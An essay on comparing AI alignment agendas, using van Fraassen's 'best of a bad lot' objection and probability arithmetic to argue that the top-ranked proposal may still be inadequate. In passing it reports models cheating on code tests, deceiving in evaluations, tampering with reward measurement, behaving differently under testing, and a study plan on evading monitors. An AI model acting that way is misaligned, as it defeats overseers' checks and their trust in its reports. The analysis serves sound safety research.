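# Comparing alignment agendas when every candidate might be inadequate

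## Why the best available alignment proposal may still fail

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines it as a system's tendency to apply its abilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Those intentions may be a developer's, a user's or a whole society's, depending on the setting. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern back at least to 1960, when Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Researchers fear that misaligned systems could cause harms ranging from unwanted behaviour in ordinary products to a catastrophic loss of human control.

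If one alignment proposal is better than the others, that is a reason to prefer it but not yet a reason to expect it to work, because all of them may fail.

An alignment agenda is a research programme that aims to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. A proposal is the specific method, or combination of methods, that an agenda offers for making a system safe. The boundaries between agendas are loose. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue by the group Arb Research, sorts the field into about 70 agendas, and its *Methodology* page says that an agenda may be defined by a shared method, a shared aim or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas don't have a proposal yet. For instance, researchers in the agenda listed as "agent foundations" look for concepts that might be useful in later plans.

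### Seven proposals

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) selects seven methods as representative of the field, and they make a convenient list of candidates.

Learning from human feedback trains a system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behaviour was better. The researchers fitted a reward model (a network that predicts those choices) and trained the agent to score well on it. A simulated agent learned something like a backflip with about an hour of human time. Developers of large language models now use the method by default. It depends on raters being able to tell good behaviour from bad.

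In learning from AI feedback, a model does much of that judging. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles and had a model use them to criticise and revise its own answers. They then had a model choose the less harmful of two answers, and those choices replaced human labels for harmfulness.

Weak-to-strong generalization is the hope that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's faulty labels will outperform that supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using a model of about GPT-2's level to supervise GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a term to the training objective that favours confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot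 answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment work.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge's verdict supplies the reward. The method assumes that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. If so, a judge could supervise debaters who know far more than the judge does.

Iterated amplification builds a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier ones. A person splits a task into parts, weaker AI helpers solve the parts, and developers train the next system to match the combined answer. The cycle then repeats with better helpers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) showed it working on algorithmic problems.

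In representation engineering, as Dung and Mai describe it, researchers feed a model material related to a concept such as honesty, find the pattern of internal activity that goes with the concept, and then strengthen or weaken that pattern to change the model's behavior.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed replacing goal-seeking agents with Scientist AI, a system that only explains and predicts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, in which a predictor estimates how probable a statement is and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers on the world. Separate software takes any actions, after using the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to cause harm.

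The researchers behind these proposals mostly make modest claims for them. Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept rather than "practical solutions we recommend deploying today". *AI safety via debate* ends with the expectation that a complete solution will need other algorithms besides debate. Bengio and colleagues do have a theorem that bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor, but it rests on assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are to begin with. It also leaves out misuse and honest mistakes, and the step that prepares the training data is so far a set of requirements without a finished algorithm. None of this counts against the work, but it means that the adequacy of all seven proposals, including the most promising, is still an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes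 that it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

### The bad-lot objection

Philosophers of science discuss this problem in connection with inference to the best explanation, which means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than the available rivals. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* takes an everyday example from the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg. A woman comes home to find the front door open, the lock broken, furniture overturned, the contents of the shelves on the floor, and her valuables missing. Nothing she sees proves that someone has broken in, but she concludes it because a burglary explains the scene better than anything else she can think of.

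Gilbert Harman coined the name "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, but people, including scientists, had long reasoned this way. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the example of smoking. Early in the twentieth century, doctors had data showing more lung cancer among smokers. Chance explained this badly, and so did the statistician R. A. Fisher's proposal that lung cancer makes people smoke. The hypothesis that smoking causes cancer explained it well, and most scientists eventually accepted it. In the textbook version of the rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out, a reasoner takes the evidence and a set of candidate explanations and concludes that the one that best explains the evidence is true.

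The best available alignment proposal may still fail because the set of candidates may not include one that works. Suppose a burglar knocks things over in the house of a resident who has never heard of burglary. The resident can think only of the wind, an earth tremor and the dog. Even if the resident compares these carefully and correctly ranks the dog as the most likely of the three, the explanation is wrong because the actual cause was never considered.

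Bas van Fraassen made this into a general objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He argued that the rule can only choose among hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so the winner "may well be the best of a bad lot". On his account, believing a hypothesis means at least thinking it more likely true than false. He accepts that comparing a hypothesis with its rivals can show that it is better than they are. But to conclude that it is probably true, we must also assume that the truth is more likely than not to be among the hypotheses considered, and the comparison does not establish that.

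The woman with the broken lock has good reason to think that her short list contains the truth, because people know a great deal about how houses get into that state. The objection does not imply that she should doubt that there was a burglar, or that the available explanations are usually all wrong. Van Fraassen calls it common sense that someone who already expects to find the truth among certain alternatives, and wants to choose one, will choose the best. But he denies that comparing the alternatives can produce that expectation. Some philosophers reply that the objection is fallacious or misguided, and others that people have a knack for thinking of the right hypotheses.

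*A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, puts the burden of proof on whoever infers that the best available candidate is true. A critic can ask for a reason to think the truth is on the list of candidates without having to show that it probably isn't. That seems right when the question is what to believe, and it is a fairly modest request.

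Even if one of the available proposals will probably work, the best one may still be more likely to fail than succeed. Van Fraassen imagines a race in which one of the first six horses will probably win, and horse No. 1 is the best of the six. It doesn't follow that anyone should predict a win for No. 1. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that one of the six wins, and that No. 1 wins 30% of those races. No. 1 then has a 27% chance of winning, so it will probably lose even though it is the best bet in the field.

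### From hypotheses to proposals

"Debate looks more promising than its rivals, so debate will probably work" has the same form as the inference about the dog. But while a hypothesis is simply true or false, a proposal is adequate only if it reaches a stated level of safety, for systems of a stated capability, by the time people need it. Several alignment proposals could also be adequate at once, whereas rival explanations of a broken lock mostly exclude one another. A candidate list's coverage is therefore the probability that at least one proposal on it is adequate, which corresponds to the probability that the truth is among the hypotheses considered.

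A ranking's hit rate is the probability that the top-ranked proposal is adequate, given that at least one proposal on the list is. Multiplying the hit rate by the probability that the list contains an adequate proposal gives the overall probability that the top-ranked proposal is adequate.

P(top-ranked proposal is adequate) = coverage × hit rate

Let T be "the top-ranked proposal is adequate" and C be "some listed proposal is adequate". The top-ranked proposal is on the list, so T implies C, and P(T) = P(T and C). By the definition of conditional probability, P(T) therefore equals P(C) × P(T given C). This identity needs no assumption about independence.

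Suppose coverage is 0.3 and the ranking is good, with a hit rate of 0.8. The top-ranked proposal then has a 0.24 chance of being adequate. The values for coverage and hit rate are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. The table shows the results for other values.

| Case | Coverage | Hit rate | Chance that the chosen proposal is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pick from seven, at most one of them adequate | 0.3 | 1/7 | 0.04 |
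| Good ranking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Good ranking, coverage doubled | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

Ranking the proposals raises the chance of success from 4% to 24%, which probably accounts for some of the appeal of comparative arguments. But even a perfect ranking, one that puts an adequate proposal first whenever the list contains one, would succeed only 30% of the time. With a 24% chance of success, the choice fails 76% of the time. Lists with no adequate proposal account for 70 of those percentage points, and choosing the wrong proposal when an adequate one was available accounts for the other 6, which are the only failures that more work on the comparison can prevent.

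Van Fraassen's missing premise follows from the same formula. A hit rate cannot exceed 1, so the chance that the top-ranked proposal is adequate cannot exceed coverage. Anyone who thinks the leading proposal will more likely than not succeed is therefore committed to coverage above one half. Coverage above one half is still not sufficient, as the last row of the table and the example of horse No. 1 show. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, "more likely than not" is also a very low standard. Someone who wants to be 95% sure of the chosen proposal needs coverage of at least 0.95, even with a flawless ranking.

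A decisive ranking of proposals cannot by itself raise coverage, because the order would be the same if every proposal on the list were much worse. For example, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the answers of different models, and converted the results into Elo scores, the scale used to rate chess players. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI feedback came out as less harmful than those trained on human feedback. But only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful. Subtracting 500 points from every model would change nothing, so the scores cannot show whether the winner is safe enough for any particular use. The experiments behind a ranking may also produce other evidence, such as a proposal passing or failing a fixed test. That evidence does bear on coverage, and would do so even if there were no rivals to compare.

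A long list of proposals may still not include an adequate one. Adding a proposal can't lower coverage, the chance that at least one on the list is adequate, but it may barely raise it if the new proposal relies on the same idea as the others. Each addition also creates another opportunity to rank the proposals wrongly.

If Großmann's argument succeeds, coverage is very low for at least one standard of adequacy. Großmann contends that even when developers have fixed exactly what a complex system should do, nobody can reliably guarantee that it will do it across open-ended deployment. The mathematical part of the argument is that, for sufficiently expressive programs, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property, and a finite number of observations cannot in general certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. The practical part is that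 monitors miss things and training optimises proxies for what people want. If an adequate proposal must provide a guarantee of this kind, all seven probably fall short, and their order makes no difference to the chance of success.

But these are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, and they leave room for narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A system can also be safe even if no one can prove it. Someone who requires only that risk stay below some level, for one kind of system in one kind of use, can accept every theorem Großmann cites and still think coverage is high. The same seven proposals may have coverage near zero by one standard and near one by another, so a coverage figure is meaningful only if its standard is specified.

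## Stating what is claimed for a proposal

A researcher who calls an alignment proposal promising may mean that it is worth working on, that it is better than the alternatives, or that it is adequate. These claims need different evidence. A proposal can be worth working on because a small experiment would show whether its main idea works, and it can be better than the alternatives because it did better on the same tests. Neither fact shows that it is adequate, meaning that it would keep a particular system safe.

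In a 2023 essay on the state of the field, one writer gives several verdicts on a single plan, which are consistent because they answer different questions. The plan starts with learning from human feedback, uses AI to extend what human supervisors can check, and then has roughly aligned systems help with the rest of the research. The writer thinks it might work and is probably the closest thing anyone has to a plausible plan, but also thinks it may well fail, finds it embarrassing that this is the best on offer, and would rather keep it as a fallback.

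In a draft posted to an alignment forum, one researcher complains that people who work on methods like these often confuse the question of whether the research is useful with the question of whether the method would work on powerful systems, where it may have flaws that no earlier test would reveal. The complaint may be partly unfair. The researcher suspects that many of these people simply don't believe in the flaws, in which case they disagree about whether the method is adequate and aren't confusing the two questions.

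The bad-lot objection applies only when someone infers that a proposal is adequate from the fact that it is better than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem with the textbook rule of inference to the best explanation to this mismatch between a comparative premise and an absolute conclusion, and describes two repairs. One is to accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough. The other is to draw a weaker conclusion, such as that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the others. Philosophers still lack a criterion for a good enough explanation, but alignment researchers can choose a level of risk and ask whether a proposal stays below it.

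Practical decisions usually need the absolute judgment. In *Is the Best Good Enough?*, Lipton (1993) gives the example of a drug with serious side effects. Before prescribing it, a doctor needs to know how likely it is to cure the patient, not just that it is more likely to do so than any other drug.

Comparing new AI systems with old ones has the same limit. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned by several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose a new model fails half as often as its predecessor, but people trust it with work where each failure does ten times as much damage. The expected harm per task is then five times as high, even though the new model is better aligned.

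Even a purely comparative claim needs a stated list of rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, imagines waking up to a messy kitchen in a flat with two roommates. Davey is on bad terms with one of them and angrily concludes that this roommate did it, without thinking of the other. The explanation is plausible, but it ranks first only because Davey considered no rivals. To prevent this, Davey proposes requiring that the winner be the best of all the easily available explanations, including those Davey would think of when calmer or hear from a knowledgeable friend.

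That rule seems sensible for alignment too. Someone who calls debate the best available proposal should have looked beyond the proposals their own colleagues work on. But even the best of the proposals that are easy to find may not work. Davey argues that a suitably refined rule avoids bad lots altogether, but it does so only because it applies late in an inquiry, once people know the subject well. Alignment research has probably not reached that stage for systems much more capable than people.

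### Reasons to pursue a proposal

Some philosophers respond to the bad-lot objection by using explanatory comparison to decide which hypotheses to investigate rather than which to believe. Nyrup (2014), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, defends a view of this kind inspired by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. On this view, a hypothesis that would explain the evidence well deserves investigation, but only the investigation can justify believing it. Peirce wrote that this kind of reasoning "commits us to nothing". It only adds a hypothesis to the list of those to test.

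Good explanations deserve attention because learning that they are true would be valuable. Nyrup compares choosing which to investigate with the choice facing treasure hunters who can search only one of two caves. The treasure is equally likely to be in either, but the larger cave could hold twice as much, so they should search that one, even though its size is no evidence that the treasure is there. Similarly, a proposal that would work for superhuman systems, if it worked at all, may deserve more effort than one that could only work for chatbots.

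An unlikely hypothesis can be well worth testing. In the 1950s physicists were puzzled by certain particle decays. Judging by the masses, the decays seemed to come from a single particle, but this was ruled out by parity conservation, the principle that, roughly, physical processes and their mirror images obey the same laws. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed that the weak interactions violate parity, and suggested experiments to check. Many of the physicists involved were fairly sure the experiments would refute the idea. Richard Feynman bet $50 to $1 that they would find no violation, and lost.

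Nyrup sets out the reasoning as an expected value calculation, which also applies to proposals. Let A mean that the proposal is adequate. Researchers test the proposal and then accept it, reject it or stay undecided, and staying undecided has a value of zero.

Expected value = P(A) × [P(accept given A) × value of a correct acceptance + P(reject given A) × value of a wrong rejection] + P(not A) × [P(accept given not A) × value of a wrong acceptance + P(reject given not A) × value of a correct rejection]

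The table uses invented figures to compare an unlikely proposal that has a good test with a likelier one that has a poor test. A correct acceptance scores 100, a wrong rejection −20, a wrong acceptance −200 and a correct rejection 10.

| | Unlikely proposal, good test | Likelier proposal, poor test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is adequate | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of acceptance if adequate | 80% | 80% |
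| Chance of rejection if adequate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of acceptance if inadequate | 1% | 15% |
| Chance of rejection if inadequate | 95% | 50% |
| Expected value of testing | 11.0 | −4.4 |

The less likely proposal is the better one to investigate, even though the other is four times as likely to be adequate. Testing the likelier one has a negative value because the test passes so many inadequate proposals that researchers who trusted the result would do worse than if they had never run the test. Nyrup's own version counts only the value of knowledge, but alignment researchers also care about money, time and the harm that a wrong acceptance could do. Including these changes the numbers, but a proposal that will probably fail can still deserve investigation.

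Researchers can have good reasons to work on a method they already expect to be insufficient, and the forum draft lists several. The method might be enough for systems only slightly more capable than people, which could then take over the research. It might become part of a better method, as tools for reading a model's internal workings probably would. Teams also learn skills from the work. The draft acknowledges that such work can turn out to be wasted, and compares it to the older computer vision research that deep learning made largely redundant.

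Dellsén (2018), in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, uses explanatory comparison for a related purpose, to find the most probable available hypothesis so that it can serve as a working hypothesis. This is closer to an ordinary ranking than Nyrup's view, which treats probability as only one consideration. Elsewhere Dellsén says that an inquirer can do no better than let the best available hypothesis guide further research.

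That is too strong if the inquirer could also look for new hypotheses. Lipton notes that scientists deciding whether to develop the best theory they have or search for a better one need an absolute judgment as well as a comparative one. Comparison may be enough to divide a budget among seven known proposals, but not to decide how much of it to spend looking for an eighth.

### What an absolute claim must specify

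Whether a proposal is adequate depends on the capability level, the tolerated risk and the deadline. A researcher who claims that a proposal is adequate has to specify all three, as well as who will carry it out.

Capability matters because a method that works on one generation of systems may fail on the next. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". This is consistent with the title if the description applies to today's models and the hard problem concerns more capable ones. *Alignment is not solved* gives a recent example of the risk. Developers greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards, and nobody could be sure beforehand that the models would stay aligned. Among the early results,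 Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations.

To set a standard, a claim that a proposal is safe needs to give the tolerated probability of harm, the kind of harm, and the period covered, as in "less than a 1% chance of a catastrophe in ten years". It also helps to say what the system must still be able to do, because a computer that nobody switches on would meet the same standard. For example, *What is it to solve the alignment problem* includes the condition that people can obtain a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI from some of the systems themselves.

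Without a deadline, a claim that a proposal is adequate easily turns into a claim that somebody could eventually make it adequate. A method that will be ready in 2035 is no use to a developer who trains a dangerous system in 2030. *Alignment is not solved* has the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable", and both statements can be true. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same distinction in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

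The answer may also depend on who does the work and how seriously they take it. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, thinks existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try. Transformer reports Greenblatt's view that it could fall to 7% with the political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. Someone who doesn't expect governments and companies to make that effort should use a higher figure.

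A complete claim about debate might go as follows. If a particular developer trains its systems by debate, following a published procedure, the chance that misalignment causes a catastrophe within ten years is below 1% for systems no more capable than the best human researchers. The procedure will also be ready before the developer trains such systems.

People can then ask about each part separately. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the debate procedure is ready in time, a 60% chance that the developer follows it fully if it is ready, and a 90% chance that it meets the standard if both happen. The chance that the developer has it in place, on time and working is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 38%. A supporter who quotes the 90% chance that debate works when used properly and a critic who quotes the 38% may not disagree about debate.

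### How proposals differ from theories

If a set of theories covers every possibility, and no two of them can be true together, exactly one of them is true. Lipton points out that a scientist who could list every possible competitor would therefore know that the truth was on the list, though no real scientist could do this. But even a complete list of proposals might not include one that keeps a certain kind of system safe by the time people need it.

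A rival's failure may move a proposal up the ranking without making it any more likely to be adequate, because several proposals may work at once. If three incompatible theories cover all the possibilities and are equally likely, refuting one raises the probability of each of the others from a third to a half. But if three proposals each have an independent 20% chance of being adequate and one fails, the other two still have a 20% chance each, and the chance that at least one is adequate drops from 49% to 36%. If the proposals share an assumption and the failure casts doubt on it, the others become less likely to work.

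Whether a proposal is adequate also depends on what people do. Smoking caused cancer whether or not doctors believed it, but debate might become adequate because researchers spend five years repairing it, or fail because a developer skips an expensive step. A low estimate of adequacy today may therefore be a reason to do more work on a proposal. Today's proposal and its improved successor also need separate assessments, since the evidence for one may not carry over to the other.

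### Comparing a proposal with its own failure

Lipton denies that there is a real gap between comparing theories and judging them absolutely. A scientist can be sure that the truth is on the list by including just a theory and its negation, because one of them must be true. People who raise the bad-lot objection grant that scientists can reliably rank the hypotheses they have. Lipton argues that scientists can then rank a theory against its negation, and that a theory that ranks higher is probably true, not just better than some rival. Scientists do seem to make comparisons like this when they ask whether something exists or whether one thing causes another.

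Dellsén replies that a bare negation usually explains nothing. In the burglary example, the negation is only the claim that it is not the case that someone broke in, stole things and made a mess. This doesn't explain the broken lock, so the burglary hypothesis automatically counts as the better explanation. But any hypothesis that explains anything would beat its negation, so a resident who had never heard of burglary could use this method to conclude that the dog did it.

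Adding "none of the above" to a longer list runs into the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival ether theory. The hypothesis that both are false makes no concrete predictions, so it would rank very low as an explanation, if anyone could rank it at all. Yet the true theory might be one of the many it covers.

Lipton also has an indirect method that avoids comparing a theory with its own negation. "Someone broke in at three o'clock" entails "someone broke in". If the more specific claim ranks above "nobody broke in", the general one must too, since a claim can't be less probable than something that entails it. Dellsén answers that this comparison is no easier than the original, because "nobody broke in" still explains nothing and is now being compared with a hypothesis that also gives the time.

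Lipton's other indirect route is to find a rival that ranks above the theory, which shows that the theory's negation ranks above it too. This method can only judge theories that rank below a rival. If a detective uses it to rule against the chief suspect, someone else becomes the chief suspect, and the same worry applies to them.

Dellsén allows that some negations might explain the evidence, but can't think of a plausible example. Proposals may provide something close to one, because "this will not keep the system safe" can have definite consequences. Suppose the standard is fewer than one serious failure per thousand tasks. If the proposal is inadequate, the system fails at least once per thousand tasks on average. The chance of completing 3,000 independent, representative tasks without a failure is then at most 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Completing them all without a failure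 is therefore good evidence against the negation, even if nobody has thought of a rival proposal. So Lipton's move works better for proposals, if the claim has a standard and testers can sample the conditions that matter.

Researchers often can't test a proposal on the systems that worry them most, because such a system may be more capable than any that exists or may behave differently when it detects a test. Without a test, the claim that a proposal will fail means only that it will fail in one of the known ways or in some way that nobody has thought of, and the second possibility predicts very little. The original problem was that the list of proposals might be incomplete. Now the list of failure modes, the conditions under which a proposal has a real chance of failing to provide safety, might be incomplete too.

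The proposal can also lose the comparison. Lipton considers a sceptic who accepts the comparison but says that the dull hypothesis, that the theory is false, will nearly always rank higher. Lipton answers that scientists often rank interesting theories above their negations. Alignment researchers have no comparable record with systems more capable than people, so they can't assume that "this will work" usually ranks above "this will not". Lipton's separate argument that people who rank theories reliably must also be good at thinking of true ones is about coverage.

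### Blaming the list instead of the inference

Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, accepts that a bad list of hypotheses leads to a bad conclusion but denies that this is a fault in the inference. Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", can also give a false conclusion when a premise is false, but we judge it only by whether it leads from true premises to a true conclusion. Schupbach thinks we should judge inference to the best explanation the same way, on the assumption that it starts from good material, which includes a list with a true hypothesis on it.

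Dellsén answers with a dilemma about what makes an inference good. The usual criterion is that the conclusion must be probable if the premises are true. Dellsén adapts an example of van Fraassen's to show that inference to the best explanation fails this test. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life and is roaming the walls. The prank is the best of the three, so they conclude that it is a prank. This conclusion is very improbable because a mouse, which they never considered, is a far more likely explanation.

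Both premises in this example are true. The noises and the missing cheese are real, and the prank is the best explanation on the list. The person never asserts that one of the three explanations is correct, so that claim is not a false premise in the argument. Modus ponens never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so Schupbach's comparison fails on the usual criterion.

Schupbach could instead use a looser criterion, on which the conclusion only has to be probable if the premises and at least one hypothesis on the list are true. For proposals, this would mean judging a ranking by its hit rate and ignoring coverage. Dellsén objects that van Fraassen was almost certainly using the usual criterion, and that some terrible reasoning meets the looser one. Suppose that a laboratory has proposed five methods for making a system safe, and the first four have failed. If at least one of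 the five works, it must be the fifth. The inference "four of this laboratory's methods have failed, so the fifth will work" would therefore meet the looser criterion, even though the laboratory's record is, if anything, a reason to doubt the fifth.

Schupbach grants that the objection is more compelling when aimed at particular inferences, and suggests that people rarely infer the best explanation unless they already think the truth is among the options. That concession is enough for alignment, because a developer deciding whether to rely on debate needs to know whether this particular list contains an adequate proposal and doesn't need to assess a form of inference in general. If the list doesn't contain one, the developer has the same problem whether the fault lies with the reasoning or with the list.

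Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, accuses van Fraassen of confusing two kinds of rationality. An ideally rational reasoner knows every possible theory, while an ordinary one knows only the theories that people have formulated. Shaffer thinks that an ordinary reasoner can rationally accept the best of these as likely, even if the truth is probably not among them. But if "likely" means more likely than not, this can't be right, because no theory on a list can be more probable than the claim that the list contains the truth. Shaffer finally defends such conclusions as the most likely of the alternatives formulated so far, which is a comparative claim that van Fraassen never disputed.

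## Ranking the proposals and checking the ranking

Anyone who ranks alignment proposals needs criteria and has to apply them accurately. Researchers were publishing criteria by 2020, and in 2026 several teams measured how well people and AI models judge research plans.

### Two comparisons from 2020

One comparison from 2020 covered eleven complete proposals for building powerful and beneficial AI with the techniques of the time. Seven used a method such as debate or amplification to supervise systems on tasks that people can't easily check, and combined it with a way of making the trained system reliable, such as tools for inspecting its internal workings. Two put similar safeguards around simpler kinds of training. The last two restricted what the system does. In "Microscope AI", the system would only learn from data, and people would extract its knowledge without letting it act. "STEM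 AI" would do science and engineering in a sandbox and know little about humans, which should make it less likely to deceive them.

The comparison used four criteria. A proposal meets the first, outer alignment, if a system that did as well as possible on its training objective would do what people want. It meets the second, inner alignment, if the system that training actually produces is aligned, since this may not be the system the developers were aiming for. The other two criteria concern competition. A team with a lead should be able to use the method without losing all of it, and the finished system should perform well compared with systems built in other ways.

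A proposal can rank first on these criteria and still be unlikely to succeed. Suppose it has an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the four are independent. Its chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A rival with a 70% chance on each would have only a 24% chance, so the first proposal is better, but it will probably fail at least one criterion. Nine of the eleven proposals depended on a technique from the same short list for inner alignment. If nothing on that list works for advanced systems, all nine will probably fail, however they are ranked.

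People who accept the criteria may still apply them differently. One reviewer objected to judging outer alignment by the best possible performance on the training objective. For almost any real objective, a system could arguably score best by tampering with the measurement so that it always gives a perfect score. Every proposal would then fail if the criterion is applied strictly, even though training might never produce a system that behaves this way.

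Another post from the same year ranked three broad approaches by their risk of a false positive, in which people believe an approach will work, try it, and end up at least as badly off as if they had not tried it or had never built the technology. The author thought it worse to trust a bad method than to pass over a good one, because when a technology threatens human survival, people lose more from a failure than they gain from a success.

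The post rated ambitious value learning, in which an AI learns what people want and provides it, as the safest of the three proposals. Iterated amplification came second. The riskiest was "normative embedded agency", in which designers build the AI to follow decision-making rules that keep it aligned.

The author reached this order without estimating probabilities, by looking for cases where one approach has all the risks of another plus others. Like value learning, amplification requires the AI to work out what people care about, so both carry the risk that it gets this wrong. Amplification adds the risk that the system comes to pursue other things as it grows more capable over many rounds. But those rounds give people regular chances to stop and check, whereas designers who rely on fixed rules of decision-making have to get a longer chain of predictions right in advance.

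The second comparison seems sounder than the first. The author counts the chances to stop and check as an advantage of amplification over fixed decision rules, but doesn't count them when comparing amplification with value learning, where they might outweigh the extra risk. Arguments of this kind work only if the riskier approach has no compensating advantage, which is hard to establish for methods described in a sentence or two.

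Even a correct ranking doesn't show how large the risks are, which could be 1%, 2% and 3%, or 97%, 98% and 99%. The post was meant mainly to demonstrate a method, and its author says the list leaves out at least one approach, building AI that imitates the human brain. Both comparisons also relied on the arguments available in 2020, and the proposal with the best arguments may not be the closest to working.

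### How well people and models judge research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agree about which of two research plans is better, and how well AI models predict their choices. The plans were for individual experiments or small studies, not complete methods for making a system safe.

The team started with 93 plans that professional researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, where one or two people work on a project for four months. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that might have motivated these plans. The team added some questions, and the model then wrote 135 new plans answering 45 questions. One plan was to measure whether an AI that can observe its monitoring system, for instance through delays in its responses, becomes better at getting past it.

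Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the results. Four of them read the three plans written for each question and scored each plan from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per plan for individual work and four more for discussion.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all revised judgments, but 68% across those in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons involved these confident judgments, so the true rate for them could easily be ten points higher or lower.

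Some of the disagreement was trivial. According to the transcripts, one researcher had misread the plan in 17% of cases, and both found the text confusing in another 6%. But clearer writing would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% that came from different views about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Researchers comparing whole agendas probably disagree more in both of these ways, since they have to predict how methods will work on systems that don't exist yet.

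For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs of plans that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. It also limited each plan to ten pairs, because one plan would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 plans. The team estimated that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had read both plans, so the estimate uses one score for each plan from the other pair of researchers who discussed it, and the two scores often came from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both plans, agreement was 83%.

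The 77% agreement therefore applies to the easier choices. Agreement should be lower when two strong plans are close in quality, as the top candidates in a ranking often are.

The best model in the August 2026 study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and guessing could have produced any of their scores. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer. The models gave too much weight to how well a plan answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both plans answered the same question.

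This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers discussed their labels and each model worked alone. Without the discussion and the confidence filter, the researchers barely agreed with one another either.

Agreement is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree only 68% of the time, so judges who agree only moderately may still be fairly accurate. But judges who share a mistaken assumption can agree nearly always and still be wrong. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and Baig and colleagues warn that the group's views may not be representative.

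Even a judge who predicted every label in TASTE would have shown only that they share these experts' preferences about single projects. The scoring scale is comparative, with a 5 for a plan on par with a full-time safety researcher's and a 1 for a plan that resembles a typical language model's output. A plan could therefore deserve a 5 even if its agenda never produces an adequate proposal.

AI systems do much better when there are results to measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems, let them design experiments, and had a separate AI agent write the code. It measured efficiency by how much compute each model needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

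*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a similar result in safety research. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results.

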